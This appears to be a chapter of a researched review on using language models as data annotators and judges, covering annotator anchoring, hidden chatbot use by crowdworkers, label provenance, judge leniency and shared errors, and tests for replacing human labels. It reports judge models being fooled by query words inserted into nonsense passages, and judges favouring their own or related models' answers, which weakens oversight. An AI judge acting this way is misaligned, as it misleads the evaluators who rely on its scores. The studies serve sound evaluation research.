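A person can be involved in every label and still contribute little. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested tags, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

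Without seeing GPT-4's suggested tags, a majority of annotators chose 40% of them. When annotators could see the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%. The team scored GPT-4 against both sets of human majority votes using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had read its suggestions. One theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 appearances to 19, which would change a health department's understanding of why people got vaccinated.

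High agreement between annotators doesn't show that they chose labels independently of a model. Only 8% of GPT-4's suggested tags were chosen by all five unaided annotators, but 38% were chosen by all five when the tags were highlighted in advance. A dataset card could report that rise in agreement as better annotation. The suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted annotators also had to answer an extra question.

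Some of the added tags may have been right, since people overlook things in a long list of themes. The task was subjective and the annotators were crowdworkers, so experts applying a clear rule might resist suggestions better. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset for classifying speakers from text, offers a way to catch what annotators miss without letting the model influence their judgement. Its annotators made their own judgement before they saw the model's output, and in several cases the model had found examples they had missed.

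Crowdworkers can also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used one for a summarising task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two crowdwork platforms in July and August 2025 and recording what participants copied, pasted and typed. They flagged participants who admitted using a chatbot or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. When they disabled copy and paste for another group on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of using a chatbot, and many others gave useless answers.

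These figures are for written answers and may not apply to labels. The flagged participants did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, against 91%), even though the chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. Most labelling is done by clicking, so the same workers might produce bad human labels rather than model labels.

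Researchers who notice model-generated answers don't always remove them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers. More than half had collected it to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four had noticed workers using language models, and six of the 44 said they had kept such answers in the data without special treatment.

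### Labels copied from an older dataset

New datasets often reuse labels from old ones, and readers can easily assume that a description of the new labelling covers every label. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in German newspaper comments, revised an existing test set. GPT-4o flagged 314 labels as possible mistakes, and three annotators relabelled those comments without seeing GPT-4o's answers, changing about 64% of the labels. The revised set has 1,591 comments, so roughly four-fifths kept their old labels without a new review.

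The paper explains all this, but if another team copies the file and calls it "reannotated by three people", its users will think that every label had three new votes. Model labels can be misdescribed in the same way. If a team copied SynDL's labels without recording which came from TREC assessors and which from GPT-4, the next team to copy them might describe the whole file as TREC data.

### Tracing the labels

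Someone who inherits an answer key can investigate it in stages, starting with the cheapest and most reliable evidence.

The data card and the paper's appendix are the first places to look for who or what assigned the labels, in which split of the data, and with what information. "Human-verified" or "expert-validated" may mean only that people approved a model's answers. It also helps to add up the counts, as SynDL shows, and to check whether a description of the test set covers every experiment in the paper.

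The next step is to compare the file with its first release, matching items by their identifiers and counting the labels added, changed or dropped. In the German test set, the share of hate speech rose from 20.7% to 25.2% after the revision, which a user could spot even without the paper. Software can also change labels without anyone relabelling the items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that the software loading its contract-review labels flipped some of the human decisions.

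If the original release is missing, individual annotators' labels are the best remaining evidence. But several columns of labels don't prove that several people labeled the data. GPT-4 scored each *Themis* sample ten times, and someone could mistake ten columns of these scores for the work of ten annotators.

Individual labels also allow a statistical test for copying. The test in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that workers who copy the same chatbot agree only because they share a source. The investigator labels the items with a likely model and groups them by its answer. Among the replies the model called harmless, for example, the test measures whether two workers' answers match more often on the same reply than on two different replies. Ana and Ben's answers should, because both will notice some of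 the harmful replies that the model missed. Two workers who copied the model would show no such extra agreement and score near zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumptions behind this test on two subjective datasets and five kinds of language model, and simulated the cheating. They found support for the test when the investigator used the same model as the workers. It is meant to catch workers who copy some answers from a chatbot and do the rest honestly or at random. It may miss someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer, and it can't work if each item has only one annotator.

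The next things to check are dates and label distributions. Labels published before capable chatbots existed are unlikely to come from one, unless a later version of the file changed them. Thousands of labels with timestamps from a single night suggest that a program produced them. A sudden change in how often each label appears is also a clue. In SynDL, subtracting the human judgments from the totals leaves about 197,000 labels, a quarter of which are "perfectly relevant". TREC's assessors gave that grade to at most about 10% of passages in any year. Part of the difference probably reflects which passages the model saw, because SynDL's pool came from systems' top ten results, where relevant passages are common. But the assessors used "highly relevant" more often than "perfectly relevant" every year, and the added labels reverse this. Rahmani and colleagues themselves noticed that GPT-4 assigned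 the top grade more readily than the assessors did.

Finally, the investigator can re-run the models someone most likely used when the labels appeared and compare their output with the key. A key that matches one model better than people agree with each other is a warning sign.

### Why a match is not proof

An accurate model can look suspicious even when no model helped produce the labels, because it can match the answer key more often than the annotators match each other. Suppose three people independently label yes/no items, and each is right 80% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of items. If the key is their majority vote, it is right 89.6% of the time, and a model that is independently right 90% of the time will match it on about 82% of items. Comparing the model with one annotator at a time doesn't solve the problem, because it would still agree with each of them on 74% of items.

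A model's output may also match the labels because the model was trained on them. Dietz and colleagues warn that some language models have trained on public test collections, so a match doesn't prove that the model produced the labels. Re-running a model released before the dataset avoids this problem, if the model is still available.

Mistakes are more informative than overall agreement. The investigator can pick out items that the re-run model clearly gets wrong and check whether the key has the same wrong answers. Careful people would get most of these items right, so if the key repeats the model's mistakes on many of them, and repeats other models' mistakes less often, copying is the most likely explanation. People and models can still make the same errors on misleading items, so a good investigator would ask a few new annotators to label the same items for comparison.

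A failure to match proves even less than a match. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to tell human scores from model scores without any accompanying text. They had one small model score the same items and compared its scores with the suspect ones. This did no better than guessing. The model scores came from many models, so re-running the wrong one may reveal nothing.

Detectors trained on known human and model scores did far better, with an average F1 of about 88 out of 100 when judging four scores at a time. Performance varied a lot with the data. On one set of preference ratings, F1 rose from 64 with one rating at a time to 85 with 16, and merging the rating scale into fewer grades reduced it. Mixing the output of several models cut F1 on another dataset from 99.8 to 66.9. More capable models were also harder to detect. An answer key written by a strong model, with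 a single yes/no label per item, is therefore hard to detect, though a key with thousands of labels provides plenty of evidence. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) treats labels that nobody can tell from human ones as a way to cut annotation costs, but any progress towards producing such labels makes tracing harder.

### What a label record should hold

Publishers can spare users most of this work by storing a short record with each label. The moderation company's relabelling changed reply 4 from harmless to harmful, and its record might look like this:

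| Field | Entry for reply 4 | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Model | Separates human labels from model labels |
| Model version | Full version name and settings | Shows which systems under test are related to it |
| Prompt | Exact text, including any policy supplied | Lets others repeat or criticise the labelling |
| Date | 14 May 2026 | Places the label before or after other changes |
| Did a person see a model's answer first? | No person reviewed the label | Identifies labels that people only approved |
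| Earlier label | Harmless (Ana harmful, Ben harmless, Chloe harmless) | Makes the change reversible |

For a human label, the source would be an anonymous code for the annotator. If the annotator changes their mind after seeing a model's answer, the record should keep both judgements so that users can recover the independent one.

A model's name alone isn't enough to identify what produced a label. Dietz and colleagues point out that providers may update or retire models without notice, after which nobody can reproduce the labels. Prompts and settings also affect the labels. In the conversational-search study, the kappa between human labels and those from the same version of GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.13 to 0.27, depending on the examples in the prompt and how much randomness the researchers allowed.

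A publisher can't tell from its records whether a crowdworker privately used a chatbot, so the entry for a crowdworker's label should say what the publisher did to check. If the publisher didn't check, "human, with no check for chatbot use" is more accurate than "human".

Dietz and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing training data document how they obtained it and how far language models were involved. The same advice makes sense for answer keys, but it doesn't bind publishers. Teams preparing a dataset for a conference or a regulator should check whether the current rules cover individual labels. Some disclosure policies would accept a general statement that a project used AI tools, which wouldn't identify the labels a model produced.

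## How model annotators differ from human ones

It matters to record who or what wrote each label because models and people make different mistakes. On some tasks models make fewer mistakes than the people they replace, but they make them on different items, and different models tend to make the same ones.

### The case for model annotators

In 2023 several research teams, including one led by Fabrizio Gilardi, reported that OpenAI's models labelled text more accurately than workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out crowdsourcing researchers' objections that these studies had tested crowdwork done badly. Many of the studies didn't remove careless workers during the project, and most judged workers individually instead of combining several people's answers. Gilardi's team, for example, collected two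 crowd labels per item and did not combine them. Some of the test data had also been online before the models' training ended, so the models might have seen the answers.

He et al. therefore compared GPT-4 with a carefully run crowdsourcing process. Their 415 workers sorted 3,177 pieces of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". All the abstracts were too recent for GPT-4 to have trained on them. The team dropped workers who did poorly, collected 20 labels per item on each of two interfaces, and tried eight ways of combining the labels. The best crowd result was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. GPT-4's small lead is fairly convincing because it is over the best of 16 crowd results.

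Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's labels from the more carefully designed interface raised accuracy to 87.5%, higher than either achieved alone. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. But only two of the eight methods for combining labels beat GPT-4 alone, and a team without gold labels wouldn't know in advance which two.

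In the best-known industrial case, Microsoft's Bing, Paul Thomas and colleagues reported that model labels for search results were "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff", in a passage quoted by Soboroff, as well as faster and many times cheaper. According to Rahmani and colleagues, Thomas's team used feedback from real searchers and chose a model and prompt whose labels matched a small sample of those searchers' preferences. Accuracy therefore meant agreement with the people who had typed the queries. Hired labellers can only estimate what those people wanted, and the model's estimates were better. This supports replacing the hired labellers, but not the searchers' own judgements, which made the comparison possible.

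*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, in which 54 models and three human experts scored the same 1,994 answers. The experts agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.80. To see whether a model would stand out among the experts, the study added it to their group and compared its average agreement with theirs. Twenty-three models fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and four were above that range. The newest models didn't always do best. Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, tracked the experts' scores more closely than GPT-5-chat did.

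Han and colleagues say that when a model judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other, this could mean either that its judgement is more reliable or that it is oversimplified. Their judges also had a correct answer to refer to, so the task was mostly to compare two texts.

Models have done worse on less constrained tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the grades another model gave them differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. Written rules don't always help. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a model tagged job adverts with the skills they asked for. Under the prompt's rules, a single mention of mentoring counted as communication only if the advert elaborated on it or gave other evidence, but the model sometimes didn't follow this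 condition, even after the researchers refined the prompt.

Newer models are stronger than all of these and may well make fewer mistakes. But even high average agreement doesn't show where the remaining mistakes fall.

### Surface cues

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) examined how nine models from four companies labelled about 4,200 passages that TREC assessors had already judged. Most of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as well as human judges had agreed with each other in earlier studies. In the most common type of disagreement, the model called a passage relevant and the assessor did not. Many of these passages contained words from the query but didn't answer it.

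To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers inserted the query at a random point in passages of 100 random English words. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these nonsense passages the top grade, "perfectly relevant". Models more often overrated real but irrelevant passages with the query inserted, though usually by only one grade. GPT-4o rarely made this error, especially on nonsense passages. Most of the large models also ignored an inserted sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer.

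A model that judges relevance by the words a passage shares with the query will look accurate on ordinary text, where shared words are usually a good clue. Labelling a search test set is harder, because many of its irrelevant passages were included for sharing words with the query. A moderation company could have the same problem if its labelling model flagged every reply containing "overdose", including replies that explain how to avoid one.

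Agreement statistics only loosely reflected this weakness. The plain prompt scored well on kappa but was much easier to fool than the others. Alaofi and colleagues mention earlier evidence that matching words sway people too. They didn't show the doctored passages to human assessors, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more easily the models were fooled than people. A team planning to relabel could run both tests with little effort by planting suspicious words in items whose labels it already knows.

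### Leniency

The same experiment shows how much generosity varies between models. The assessors called 33% of the passages relevant.

| Model and prompt | Passages it called relevant | Share of those that assessors also called relevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 32% | 69% |
| GPT-4, asked to explain its answer | 31% | 68% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 53% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Opus, plain prompt | 61% | 49% |
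| Llama 3 70B, plain prompt | 63% | 49% |
| Command-R+, plain prompt | 84% | 39% |

GPT-4 was far more generous than the assessors, but became slightly stricter than them when the prompt asked for an explanation, so leniency depends on both the model and the prompt. The models' negative labels were much more trustworthy than their positive ones. In every row of the table, assessors agreed with at least 82% of the model's rejections.

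Leniency also appears outside search. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that models rating a response without a reference answer tend to bunch scores near the top of the scale, which produces many ties. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana asked 15 open-weight models, some of them small, whether simple claims were true, and found a general bias towards "yes". In just over half of the pairings they examined, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%.

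Correlation can hide a consistent difference in strictness. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low. Its scores might correlate with people's at 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. The simplest check is to count how often the model and the human annotators use each label on the same sample. Changing the prompt may then remove much of the difference, but it won't fix errors that depend on whose text the model is reading.

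### Favouring familiar text

Models often give their own writing high scores, and it is hard to tell whether the writing deserves them. If GPT-4o scores its own answers above another model's, its answers may simply be better. Comparing GPT-4o's scores for its own answers with human scores doesn't isolate self-preference either, because GPT-4o may score all models' answers higher than humans do.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these explanations with a regression, a statistical method that estimates several effects at once. In simplified form:

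judge's score = judge's general leniency + b × human score + bonus for its own text + bonus for its family's text

Here b measures how closely the judge follows human opinion. Suppose b is 0.8, the judge has no general leniency, and its bonus for its own text is 0.25. If people rate the judge's answer and a rival's at 0.5 each, the judge gives the rival's 0.40 and its own 0.65, and only the 0.25 difference counts as self-preference.

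Researchers collected 5,364 answers from nine models. Three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness, and the same nine models also acted as judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The biases were small, but so were the differences between good models. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the bias.

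The method relies on accurate human scores. If the raters missed a real difference in quality, the regression could attribute it to favouritism. This is a particular concern for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models. Missed quality differences are a less convincing explanation for the family bonus, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of the much older Claude 2. The results stayed similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with those of models from another family.

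Dietz and colleagues attribute self-preference to the probabilities that language models assign to text. A model tends to rate text more highly when it assigns that text a high probability, as it usually does with its own output. It has less scope to favour its own family when it labels human-written web pages. In the moderation company's dataset, every item is a chatbot reply, so a labelling model related to the chatbot might approve replies that an unrelated annotator would flag.

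Model annotators can favour models that resemble them, and using a labelling model from another company doesn't fully remove this bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 models on 8,707 exam questions, each in a multiple-choice and a free-text form. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its answers resembled each judge's, beyond what their accuracies would predict. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, including models from other families, even after controlling for accuracy.

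A preference for familiar style can't be the whole explanation, because a judge model that has learned the same false claim as the model it grades will mark that error as correct however it is worded.

### Questions the model cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model marks answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. The study used 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test, and 160 new questions on business and finance, each of which took about an hour to write. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled every answer from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. One of their tasks was to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the analysts on that task.

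| Questions | No reference answer | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Those GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Those GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Self-written references did not raise agreement on the questions where GPT-4o needed help (bottom row), although they appear to be an easy improvement in the top row. They may even have lowered it, but the drop from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error. A human-written reference raised agreement on those questions to almost the level of the rest.

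Even a small model could grade well when given human references. When judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference scored 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own reference scored 0.52. When judges chose between two answers, GPT-4o did better, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

The human references were useful mainly because they were correct. When Krumdick and colleagues used only GPT-4o answers that people had checked, the results were not significantly different from those with human-written references. Deliberately wrong references were worse than none, cutting kappa from 0.46 to 0.21. The analysts had also worked from the human-written solutions, which probably raised their agreement with judges given the same solutions. This matters less for finance calculations, which have one right answer, than it would for essays.

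Wrong reference answers are a problem in practice. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 that the team checked were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got zero, and concluded that the three points lay on a straight line. The true area is 3, so a correct answer would contradict the reference.

As models improve, their remaining failures will be on the hardest questions, which evaluators use to compare the best systems. A team that can check only some reference answers should therefore start with those for hard questions.

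### Why models from different companies share errors

One remedy is to have several models label each item and take the majority vote. This works if their errors are independent, because most of them are then unlikely to be wrong about the same item.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two leaderboards to test whether models make errors independently. On one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Comparing models with random choice exaggerates how unusual their agreement is, because exam writers design some wrong answers to be tempting,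 and people would also converge on those.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors, which explains some of the overlap. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. One plausible reason is that better models no longer make simple mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions with misleading wording or with wrong answers that are common in the web text they were all trained on.

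Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority answer served as the truth. Kohli measured the correlation between each two models' errors, which would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if they always coincided. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

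9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At that level of correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the nine had been equally accurate but independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

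Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had more correlated errors (0.60) than OpenAI's two models did (0.44). Keeping only the best model from each company left seven judges, equivalent to 1.9 independent votes.

Kohli purposely included many sentence pairs that divide people, so some of these "errors" are answers that a sizeable minority of people gave. That doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed correct answers. Kohli estimates that human panels of similar size are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people's errors aren't independent either. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because Kohli measured people's errors against the majority answer of the same group.

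Gorbett and colleagues explain why mixing model families can achieve so little. Two models can both accept a false claim by coincidence or because their errors are correlated. Suppose each accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time:

0.20 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.098

Reducing the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. In the experiments, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by about 0.1. Joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activations but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Two accurate models from the same family may therefore be better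 than a less accurate but more varied pair.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without human labels. For example, the evaluator asks both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the right answer is. The check misses cases where both models confidently give the same wrong answer and reject the right one.

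A mixed panel still helps against self-preference, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend one when no human scores are available, but it can't correct an error that most of its members make. Combining nine models gained almost nothing over the best of them, whereas adding GPT-4 to a crowd in He and colleagues' experiment gained about four points over GPT-4 alone. The contrast is suggestive, although the tasks were different.

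### What happens to disagreement

The minority opinions that a majority vote discards matter most for labels about offence, harm or values. Suppose 30% of the moderation company's users find a certain kind of joke harmful. A filter that never flags such jokes can get full marks against a majority-vote key. If the 30% are mostly members of the group the jokes mock, their objections count as mistakes under that key.

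When people label a dataset, their individual votes may be saved, and another team can then count them differently. A single model label has no votes behind it, and running the model ten times or using nine different models doesn't recreate the human votes. In Kohli's experiment, at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, yet all nine models agreed on 319. On an item where 80% of people agree, nine people drawn at random would be unanimous only about 13% of the time. The models disagreed somewhat more on items that divided people, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.30).

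Researchers can instead train a model to predict the spread of human answers, for example that 70% of people would call a joke harmless. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reports success with this. The main obstacle to this approach is a lack of training data, because most datasets keep only one label per item and so don't record disagreement.

There is less evidence on whose views a model's labels match. Dietz and colleagues cite research showing gender and cultural biases in language models, and argue that model judges favour dominant perspectives and penalise unusual but valid answers. They don't measure this effect in search labels, and they say doing so would require human judges from a range of social and cultural backgrounds. Some developers ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, but Dietz and colleagues cite emerging evidence that this approach has limits.

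Validation studies can easily miss the problem if their human annotators have similar backgrounds. The experts in *Judge's Verdict* were North American professionals with degrees and native-level English. They were a reasonable choice for checking answers about company documents, but "human-like" in that study means similar to those experts. A model that passed could still be bad at predicting what teenagers in Lagos find offensive.

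### Biases in human labels

Human annotators also have biases, some of which models avoid. Alaofi and colleagues note that an assessor's standards drift during a session. A passage may seem very relevant until the assessor sees a better one and starts giving similar passages lower grades. A model that reads each passage separately doesn't have this problem.

People also disagree about questions that look factual. Krumdick and colleagues gave their analysts a written solution to every question, and all three still gave the same verdict only 54% of the time. The team discarded the 13% of cases with no clear consensus. In the *Play Favorites* data, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between the trained raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. (Most scores were high, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.)

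Replacing human annotators with a model doesn't necessarily remove human biases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. It also warns that human annotations may no longer be a reliable ground truth in some settings.

A disagreement between a model and a human annotator doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong. Agreement studies usually count the human label as correct, which lowers a model's score whenever the model is right and the person is wrong. A fairer comparison would check both labels against an outside source or, for opinions, against the people whose views the label is supposed to represent, as Microsoft did with its searchers.

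## Testing whether a model's labels can stand in for people's

Before replacing any human labels, a team can test a labelling model on its own data. The team has people label a random sample, decides how well the model must perform, then runs the model on the same items and compares the two sets of labels. The comparison needs care because a model can agree with people on 96% of items and still miss most of the harmful ones.

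### Drawing the sample

The team should draw the sample at random from the items the model will label. If the team picks clear cases, or drops the items that divided its annotators, the model will look better than it is. The annotators should not see the model's answers, and nobody should have used the sampled items to write or adjust the prompt. At least three people should label each item, because the team needs to know how often people agree with each other to judge the model's rate of agreement with them.

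Published tests require roughly 50 to 100 items, which is enough to compare a model with people on average but not enough to check a rare label. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, a sample of 100 will contain about five harmful replies, too few to give a good estimate of how much harm a model misses. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 50. A relevance judgment at TREC cost about 17 cents, and at that price three labels for each of 1,000 replies would cost about $500.

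The team needs people to check some of the replies that the model didn't flag, as well as those it did. Checking only the flagged replies would save money and reveal the false alarms, but it wouldn't reveal any of the harmful replies that the model missed.

### What raw agreement hides

Suppose the moderation company has people label 1,000 replies, and they mark 50 as harmful. The labelling model marks 30 as harmful, including 20 of the 50 that people marked.

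| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: harmful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Model: harmless | 30 | 940 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model agrees with people on 960 of 1,000 replies, or 96%, but it misses 30 of the 50 harmful ones. A program that marked every reply harmless would agree with people on 95% of them.

Kappa reveals most of the problem because it corrects for chance agreement. Two annotators who marked 5% and 3% of replies as harmful at random would agree on 92.3% of them (0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.97), so an observed agreement of 96.0% gives a kappa of (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.48. The program that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

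However, kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the model makes. A second model that found all 50 harmful replies but wrongly flagged 93 harmless ones would also have a kappa of 0.48. The first model's labels would put the chatbot's rate of harmful replies at 3%, and the second's at 14%, when people put it at 5%. A team should therefore report two more percentages for each label: the share of people's uses of the label that the model matched, and the share of the model's uses that people agreed with. For "harmful", these are 40% and 67% for the first model, and 100% and 35% for the second.

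These rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 harmful replies. A 95% confidence interval for the first model's miss rate runs from about 46% to 72%.

### How much bias high agreement allows

Even very high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of the systems under test. In Proposition 2, Dorner and colleagues show how large the error can be. Suppose a model's answer key is right on 90% of yes/no items. A system that makes all of the labelling model's mistakes will match the key on the 10% of items where the key is wrong, so it scores ten points too high, while a system that makes none of those mistakes scores ten points too low.

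Suppose filter X has a true accuracy of 80% and shares all the labelling model's mistakes, while filter Y has a true accuracy of 98% and shares none. Measured against the model's labels, X scores 90% and Y scores 88%, so X ranks higher even though Y is 18 points more accurate.

If the labelling model agrees with the true labels on a fraction r of a system's outputs, the system's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the correct order of two systems only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by only a few points, so an evaluator would need more than 99% agreement on every system tested to be sure of ranking them correctly.

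This is a worst case, and the TREC comparisons were much better than the bound. But an evaluator can't tell from an agreement rate alone how far the errors favour some systems over others. On tasks with more than two possible labels, agreement can also vary from one system to another, so a rate measured on last year's systems may not hold for a new one.

### People as the yardstick

No single kappa threshold suits every task, so the natural baseline for a model's agreement with people is the kappa between people on the same items.

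*NormasTCU* (2026), a search dataset in Brazilian Portuguese, compared four human annotators with six model annotators, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. It measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 between pairs of people, from 0.63 to 0.91 between pairs of models, and from 0.32 to 0.53 between a person and a model. Every model-human pair agreed less than every pair of people, even though most model-human pairs had "moderate" agreement by the usual rules of thumb. The models leaned towards calling documents relevant, and the ones with the weakest leaning agreed best with people.

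The ranges here don't overlap, so the conclusion is easy to draw. When ranges overlap, the team needs a rule for deciding whether the model is close enough.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a rule for deciding whether a model's labels can stand in for people's. The evaluator leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the remaining annotators.

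For example, leaving out Chloe on the company's original ten replies means comparing her labels and the model's with Ana's and Ben's. On replies 3 and 6, Ana, Ben and the model agree and Chloe differs, so the model does better. On the other eight, Chloe and the model agree with the same number of the remaining annotators, and a tie counts in favour of both. The model therefore does at least as well as Chloe on 100% of replies, and Chloe does at least as well as the model on 80%.

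The evaluator repeats this for every annotator and each time runs a paired significance test on the two rates. Because model labels are cheaper, Calderon and colleagues first subtract an allowance from the person's rate: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model wins against an annotator if its rate is significantly above this reduced rate. Running several tests makes a win by chance more likely, so the evaluator uses a stricter significance threshold. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

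Ten replies would be far too few for the significance test. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. If a team can afford only one expert, they suggest recruiting non-experts and testing whether the model matches the expert better than the non-experts do.

They tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets, but results varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. In a dataset of replies to young LGBTQ people seeking emotional support, all the models passed when rating sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine qualities, which a single pass for the whole dataset would not have shown.

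When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models, the models passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 0.3 and failed on almost every one below 0.05. Their recommended values make the test most forgiving when the annotators are experts, whose labels are usually the most reliable. They justify this by the cost of expert time, but also say that the consequences of mistakes should count. If a missed threat could get someone hurt, a team has good reason to choose a smaller allowance than the recommended one.

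A more serious problem is that a program can pass without ever assigning a rare label. Suppose three annotators all gave the company's 1,000 replies the labels in the table above. The model does worse than each person on the 40 replies it got wrong and ties on the other 960. Its rate is 96% and each person's is 100%, so it trails by 0.04 and passes easily, even with the crowdworker allowance of 0.1. The program that never flags anything trails by 0.05 and passes too.

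Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose weighting the items so that each label counts equally. With that weighting, the model trails by about 0.31 and fails even with the expert allowance, because it is wrong on 60% of the harmful replies and about 1% of the harmless ones. A team testing labels for harm should use the weighted version.

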